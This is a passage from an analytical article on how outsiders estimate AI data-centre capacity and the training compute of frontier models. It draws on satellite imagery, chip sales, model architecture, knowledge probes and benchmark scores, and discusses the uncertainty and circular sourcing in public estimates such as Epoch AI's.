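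Better support came from Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and gave the site's size as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Those figures are close to Epoch AI's 340 MW and to the total of 230,000 GPUs from earlier reports. Anthropic had good reason to check the number of GPUs, since it was about to pay to use them.

The second, much larger correction concerned Colossus 2, xAI's next site. On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk posted that it was operational and the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", with an upgrade to 1.5 GW due in April. Earthjustice's *60 Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI Southaven Mississippi* quotes the post. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that, within days, Epoch AI published a satellite image showing only about 350 MW of cooling. The site's advertised 550,000 GPUs would need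 well over a gigawatt.

xAI was using less than 350 MW for computing, because some of the cooling equipment was unfinished. Epoch AI now estimates 239 MW of IT power for that month, 490 MW for early April and 946 MW for mid-June. It doesn't expect the site to reach 1.5 GW before early 2027. Musk's figure was about four times too high when he posted it, and the site took another five months to come close to it.

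SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, made a more cautious claim in the *S-1/A* it filed in June 2026 to offer shares to the public. The filing states that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". If Colossus 1 accounted for 0.3 GW, Colossus 2 provided about 0.7 GW, less than the 1 GW Musk had claimed for it in a January post. False statements carry more legal risk in a filing than in a post, which may explain the lower figure.

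Observers have also estimated a company's figures correctly before it published them. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers at the site by 22 August 2025 and calculated that they could remove about 200 MW of heat, enough for roughly 110,000 GPUs. SpaceX's filing later gave the same number of processors. SemiAnalysis has many industry contacts and may have heard the number elsewhere, so its estimate wasn't necessarily independent.

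SpaceX almost certainly used "GB200 processor" to mean a single GPU. If each processor were a module with two GPUs, the 210 MW of electricity in the filing would provide 0.95 kW per GPU, about half of what a GPU and its share of the server use at Abilene.

### Counting chips as they are sold

Another method uses the chip maker's accounts instead of evidence from buildings. An analyst divides revenue from AI chips by an average price to get the number sold, then estimates how many went to each customer.

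Nvidia's data-centre sales from late January 2025 to late October 2026 came to roughly $460 billion. The price per GPU is less certain. Epoch AI's cost model puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is about $54,000 per GPU at Abilene's power use per GPU. Nvidia's sales were the equivalent of 8.5 million Blackwell GPUs at that price, or 11.5 million at $40,000 each. Both figures are crude, because the revenue includes older chips and separate networking equipment, and server makers add their own charges to the price customers pay.

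Even so, the sales figures again rule out the reading that Huang's post meant racks, because OpenAI would have needed between 63% and 85% of everything Nvidia sold in 21 months. They can't confirm the smaller reading, since 100,000 GPUs are only about 1% of the total, too small to distinguish from rounding error.

Analysts can check the total against supplies of parts. Each Blackwell GPU needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins to the processor through advanced packaging. If memory makers sold Nvidia 60 million suitable stacks in a year, for example, Nvidia could have made at most 7.5 million of these GPUs. TSMC's packaging capacity sets a similar limit. Neither limit depends on Nvidia's public statements about its customers. However, memory makers and TSMC are suppliers too, and outsiders often learn their volumes from industry analysts instead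 of audited accounts.

Dividing the total among customers is the weakest step, because Nvidia's accounts don't name its largest direct customers. If an unnamed customer accounted for 16% of $100 billion in quarterly revenue, it could have bought as many as 400,000 GPUs at $40,000 each. An analyst who assigned them to the wrong developer would make a bigger error than any in the Astra statements. The mistake over Broadcom's mystery customer was of this kind.

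Comparing chip sales with the chips in known data centres gives a rough idea of how much computing capacity outsiders haven't located. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the hub's first 13 American sites held about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

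The two methods aren't fully separate either. Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chip purchases on its study of xAI's data centres, and uses some evidence from Amazon's data centres in the same way. It says it avoids using such figures to check the sites they came from. For xAI, though, there is no independent sales estimate to compare with the satellite pictures.

### Capacity and use

The number of chillers at a site limits how many chips it can run, but the chips may do much less than that limit allows. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Usage can be lower still at new sites. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a report by *The Information* that power and cooling faults took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. Assuming 206 MW of uninterrupted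 training in those months would therefore overestimate the site's training compute.

Pictures taken from above also don't show whose model is running. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 from a competitor in the middle of 2026, but when Epoch AI examined a picture from 15 June, it found no major changes since February apart from some solar panels next door. Computing use at Colossus 2 is even harder to attribute, because SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic and the programming company Cursor all use the site.

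Thermal cameras have the same limitation. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes thermal drone footage from late January 2026 of working turbines at the gas plant in Mississippi that powers xAI's data centre. The footage is good evidence that the plant was generating electricity, but the turbines would have been just as hot whether the GPUs were training a model or answering users' questions.

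A training run can also span several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI thinks developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first. But if a developer did connect its sites, the capacity of a single site would no longer limit the run, and an observer would have to find every site and learn that they were connected.

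### Hidden sites and international agreements

Some data centre designs unintentionally make it hard to tell from outside how many chips they hold. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. Amazon's figure of half a million chips for Project Rainier is therefore harder to check than Nvidia's figure for Colossus. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. A developer can also rent many sites of under 100 MW, which attract less attention and may together provide a lot of computing capacity.

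Data centres are harder to observe outside the United States, because researchers often have fewer permits to work with. In China, a substation may stand inside an ordinary rectangular building, with only the cables visible. Researchers can still detect large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has the computing capacity of roughly 78,000 H100s, about 7% of that of Colossus 2. At 35% utilisation, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic, so even a site much smaller than the largest American ones could support a very large training run.

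An American official has alleged that DeepSeek trained a model on banned Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. Satellite pictures could help find candidate buildings, but the cooling equipment on a roof wouldn't show whether the servers inside use Blackwell or Huawei chips, since both need cooling.

Researchers studying how countries might verify an AI agreement generally treat satellites as one tool among several. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model privately, while Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images. These gaps would matter to an international inspector, who would have to persuade a suspicious government that others would reach the same count.

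*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguishes between building an unauthorised data centre and carrying out an unauthorised training run. Satellites and energy monitoring need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, but they are much better suited to finding unauthorised data centres than unauthorised runs. An authorised data centre can host an unauthorised run without any change to its appearance. To detect such a run, inspectors would need access to the site or to records from the chips.

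*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one way to provide those records. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the record. The scheme also relies on tracking who owns the chips, since inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about.

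## Estimating training compute from the model and its performance

While physical evidence concerns the machines, other methods start from the finished model. Outsiders can use the model, and they can also inspect its internals if the developer has released it for download.

### Counting operations in an open model

An outsider can check an open model's parameter count by adding up the sizes of the layers in its published files. Epoch AI demonstrates this on the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The layers add up to about 210 million parameters, compared with the 213 million Google reported.

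Epoch AI then counts the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP for each token the model reads. Training takes three times as much per token, and Google trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, so the total is about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is almost 40% too high. The main reason is that 62 million of the parameters are in tables where the model looks up each word without doing any arithmetic. Leaving them out lowers the estimate to 6.8 × 10¹⁸. In a large modern model, such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, so the shortcut is more accurate.

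The weak point is the number of tokens. The model's files don't record how much text the developer used, so the estimate relies on the developer's own figure. OpenAI released the files for gpt-oss-120b without a token count, for example. A published figure can also be ambiguous, because it may refer to the tokens collected or to the total processed in training. If a developer collected 5 trillion tokens and trained on them three times, the formula should use 15 trillion. Epoch AI still prefers this method to the hardware-based one whenever it has the inputs, because this method requires no assumption about utilisation.

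### Guessing the size of a closed model

The speed of a closed model's answers gives some indication of its size. To produce each new token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so a server with eight of them can read about 27. If a model answers at 100 tokens a second on such a server, it can't be reading more than 270 gigabytes per token, which is 270 billion active parameters at 8 bits each. But the developer might use a GB200 NVL72 rack, which can read about 21 times as fast and would raise the limit to almost 6 trillion. A developer can also tune a model to answer faster, as OpenAI did with Astra, which makes the model look smaller than it is.

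Price is also a clue to a model's size. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model with ten times the active parameters should cost roughly ten times as much to run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reports that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Lockwood thinks the gap probably reflects the model's size. It may also reflect a shortage of chips or a bigger profit margin.

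Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of estimates from price and speed at a factor of two or more, and instead proposes measuring how many obscure facts a model knows. Better training methods can make a small model reason well, but no model can work out a fact like the year a minor bridge opened. It has to store such facts, and storing more of them takes more parameters.

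Li tested 93 open models of known size and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly. When Li predicted each model's size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 either way. For closed models, the method gives about 2.0 trillion parameters for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. These four estimates are less certain than those below 1 trillion, because only two open models above 1 trillion were available for calibration.

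The method also underestimates a model's size when the model declines questions it could have answered. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to later versions refusing more questions, which is surely right. With a slope of 16 points per tenfold increase in size, a model that declines an extra 5% of the questions, all of which it could have answered, appears to be half its true size.

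GPT-4 provides a rough check on the method. Its score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, but the leaked account gives 1.8 trillion. If the leak is right, the estimate is too low by almost a factor of three, which is just inside Li's range.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses a related method to estimate a model's minimum size from how well it predicts the next word of scripture, classic novels and other texts that almost every developer trains on. A minimum could show that a developer understated its model's size, but not that a supplier exaggerated it.

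These memory tests mainly reflect total parameters, but the architecture formula uses active ones. DeepSeek-V3, Beam and gpt-oss-120b have between 18 and 23 times as many total parameters as active ones. At a ratio of 20, GPT-5 would have about 100 billion active parameters.

The analyst must then guess the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Beam were all trained on between 14 and 24 trillion, but gpt-oss-120b may have been trained on several times as many. If the guess about size is accurate to within a factor of 2.5, the guess about tokens to within a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the compute estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 4.

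### From benchmark scores to compute

Epoch AI has another method that doesn't require knowing a model's size or its number of training tokens. It collects scores on benchmarks (standard tests) for models whose training compute is known, and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It uses these curves to estimate a closed model's compute from its score on each benchmark, then takes the median of the estimates. It fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it expects leading closed models to be at least that efficient.

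Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. Across seven estimates, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. The method also placed two models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when their true compute was below it. One of them, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵.

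That is a respectable result, but outsiders could already calculate the compute of every test model. A closed model may differ in ways that bias the estimate.

The most obvious bias comes from improvements in training efficiency. The blogger tmychow assumes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that developers get four times as much from the same compute each year. At that rate, a model released a year after the ones used for calibration would seem to have used four times its true compute. Li found that open models of a fixed size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores for this reason.

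Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, causes a similar error. The small model's scores then partly reflect the larger model's training compute, which isn't counted in the small model's total. Few developers have been as explicit about this as Anthropic, whose chief executive has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

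Reinforcement learning is the biggest obstacle to estimating training compute from a model's performance. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques introduced around September 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Models trained this way also do more computation while answering, which raises their scores further. Epoch AI therefore doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate compute for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. The compute used for reinforcement learning is also hard to estimate separately and add to the total. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI allowed for anything from 1% to 30% of the original model's compute.

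A better test of all these methods would be a closed model whose developer revealed its training compute after outsiders had estimated it. There doesn't seem to be a clear case. The closest is the start-up Inflection's statement that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch AI recorded 10²⁵ because Inflection had reported that much for an older, weaker model. If both Inflection statements are right and the newer model used at least as much compute as the older one, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection did not train GPT-4 and may itself have relied on a public estimate.

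### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two Epoch AI publications imply very different amounts of training compute for GPT-4.5. Its list of models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently estimated from benchmark scores. Its spending analysis assumes that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those ranges imply between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.7 to 7.7 times the figure in the list.

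The hardware range is more believable. The list gives GPT-4.5 only 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o, although OpenAI charged at least ten times as much for it. If GPT-4.5 had ten times the active parameters, the list's figure would mean that OpenAI trained it on about a sixth as many tokens. The hardware range could be too low, because it rests partly on satellite images of one Microsoft site in Arizona, and Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying, "We had to go to multicluster training."

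These figures matter for Epoch AI's argument that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The argument mixes several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August | Public fact |
| OpenAI's spending on research and training compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025 | Press reports of OpenAI's finances, including projections |
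| GPT-4.5 was a very large training run | Epoch AI's inference about the site and dates |
| Better post-training can replace about 90% of pretraining compute | Epoch AI's rough estimate from limited data |
| OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute to do this with a model as large as GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's inference from competition and release dates |

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the newer techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would reach the same performance. The example explains why OpenAI could have used less compute for GPT-5 and why it might have wanted to, but it doesn't measure how much compute GPT-5 used.

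Li's size estimate allows a rough check that Epoch AI didn't have. With 100 billion active parameters, GPT-5 would have needed about 180 trillion training tokens to match even the low end of the hardware range for GPT-4.5, nearly eight times what Reflection used for Beam. At the top of Li's range, about 315 billion active parameters, it would have needed 58 trillion, which is high but possible. Epoch AI's "very likely" therefore seems fair, although heavy reinforcement learning would narrow the gap. If the benchmark figure for GPT-4.5 were right after all, a model at the top of Li's range would have needed only 34 trillion tokens, and the claim would be much weaker.

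Epoch AI also predicted that "GPT-6" would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since called Astra's training run its largest so far, which would confirm the prediction if OpenAI meant largest in FLOP.

### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours. It based the GPU-hours on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It acknowledges that both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

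The estimate for Grok 3 has the same basis. Epoch AI lists that model at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk, and lists Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ on the same basis. If we take xAI literally, Grok 4 used 100 times as much compute as Grok 2, or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is six times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI was right not to take this literally, because running all 200,000 GPUs at Colossus for the 142 days between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4, at 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would have added only 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

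Epoch AI's figures aren't fully consistent either. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million H100-hours requires 57% utilisation in 16-bit terms, which is above the usual range, and reinforcement learning normally lowers utilisation. At 35%, the same hours yield about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figures would be consistent if xAI trained in 8-bit precision, but that is another assumption. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is also only 9% higher than its estimate for Grok 3, although xAI presented reinforcement learning as a major addition. Epoch AI may have revised one estimate and not the other.

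Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's training cost by two methods, one based on rental prices and the other on hardware depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both calculations depend on the same assumptions about the length and scale of the run, so the match isn't evidence for those assumptions.

### Confidence labels and circular sourcing

Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined the confidence labels in its database as 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the inputs are second-hand. The interval around GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then run from 7 × 10²³, far below the EU's threshold, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, above the estimate for Grok 4, though people who quote the estimate rarely mention this range.

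A figure that the developer reports directly counts as "Confident", on the grounds that there is little room for error. This is true of arithmetic errors, but the developer could also be dishonest. The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses different labels but has the same problem. It labels the figures for both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B "high-precision", although Meta published Llama's parameter and token counts and xAI did not publish Grok 3's.

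Some entries are based on even less information. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the list gives 3.4 × 10²⁵, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The conversion is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "3.4e25" in a spreadsheet would be unlikely to guess that it is based on a casual remark about cost.

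Other people then build on these numbers:

- BOND, an investment firm, used Epoch AI's data in a chart of training compute that highlights Grok 3.
- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites the Grok 4 estimate as the largest to date, in a question about when someone will pass 10²⁷ FLOP.
- Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used the database to forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, partly to inform regulators. Only 44 of the 70 notable new models from 2023 had a compute figure at all.

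An analyst trying to confirm Nvidia's account of Colossus could find several respectable sources for a training run of the right size, but they all trace back to xAI and Musk, and to a cluster that Nvidia had advertised. Transformer is unusually open about this kind of dependence. Its article on large models discloses that the writer had copy-edited the Epoch AI piece, one of its main sources.

To avoid circularity, Epoch AI advises users to leave out compute figures derived from benchmarks when studying how compute affects benchmark scores, and its database has a field for filtering them. Users checking suppliers' statements against the database could likewise read the notes on how Epoch AI made each estimate and leave out any that rely on those statements.

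Financial accounts are a more independent check. Epoch AI converts FLOP figures for models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into dollars and compares them with the companies' disclosed spending on compute. A final training run can't cost more than its developer's total spending on compute for development, so the comparison could expose a gross overestimate.

### Closed models of 2026

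Nobody appears to have published an estimate of training compute for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading closed models of 2026. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a capability score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, but this score does not measure training compute.

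The benchmark method would work poorly for Astra even without the problem of reinforcement learning. The largest model in Epoch AI's accuracy test was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware cases for Astra are between 4 and 47 times that, so the analyst would be extrapolating far beyond the data.

Astra has also scored close to the maximum on some benchmarks. The newsletter Latent Space reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. An S-shaped curve relating score to compute is almost flat at that level, so a change of one percentage point in the score would move the compute estimate about 11 times as far, on a logarithmic scale, as it would near 50%.

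The architecture method isn't much better. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by the EU, states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so there is no earlier model's pretraining to add. But the EU's template requires only broad ranges for the amount of data, and the top range for text is more than 10 trillion tokens.

Latent Space also called Astra "lightly looped", which OpenAI has not confirmed. A looped model passes each token through some of its layers more than once, so each parameter in those layers is used in more computations than the formula assumes. If half of the layers ran twice, the formula would underestimate the true compute by a third.

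Methods that start from the model are therefore weakest for the new, very large models that suppliers most like to talk about. As a result, nobody can check forecasts of these models' training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. OpenAI may already have reached that scale with Astra, or it may have used far less compute.

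### Combining the two estimates

An analyst who has both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate should first check that they cover the same stages of training and don't share a source. If both depend on the same executive's remark, averaging them doesn't make the result more reliable.

If they are independent, the analyst can average them on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the more certain one. Suppose the hardware estimate is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, good to within a factor of 2, and the architecture estimate is 10²⁶, good to within a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is twice the first, so the second estimate gets a quarter of the weight:

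log C = 0.8 × log(4 × 10²⁶) + 0.2 × log(10²⁶)

This gives about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, accurate to within a factor of 1.9. The two estimates differ by a factor of 4, which errors of this size can explain. If the architecture estimate were 10²⁵ FLOP instead, they would differ by a factor of 40, and the analyst should look for a mistake before averaging them.

One way to compare the two estimates is to calculate the utilisation that would make them equal. For Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 it was about 35%, which is a normal level. A result of 5% suggests that the chip count is too high for the run. The supplier may have exaggerated the count or described the whole cluster, or the developer may have used many of the chips for experiments. Leaving reinforcement learning out of the token count would also lower the calculated utilisation.

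A result of 80% suggests that the count omits some hardware, perhaps at a second site or from a rival supplier. In a dispute over export controls, the missing hardware could be chips the developer doesn't want to admit having. The result could also have an innocent explanation, such as the developer training in 8 bits, or starting from an older model and quoting the tokens used to train both.

Even a rough estimate of Astra's size could narrow the range for its training compute. Suppose Li's test gave 5 trillion parameters, and one in twenty was active. The low hardware case, 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would then correspond to about 107 trillion training tokens. The high case of 1.8 × 10²⁷, which already allows for the opening dates at Abilene, would correspond to 1,200 trillion, about 50 times what Reflection used for Beam. Unless reinforcement learning made up most of the difference, that would be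 a reason to doubt the high case. It would cast little doubt on the figure of 100,000 GPUs, because a shorter run or lower utilisation would explain lower compute just as well as fewer GPUs would.
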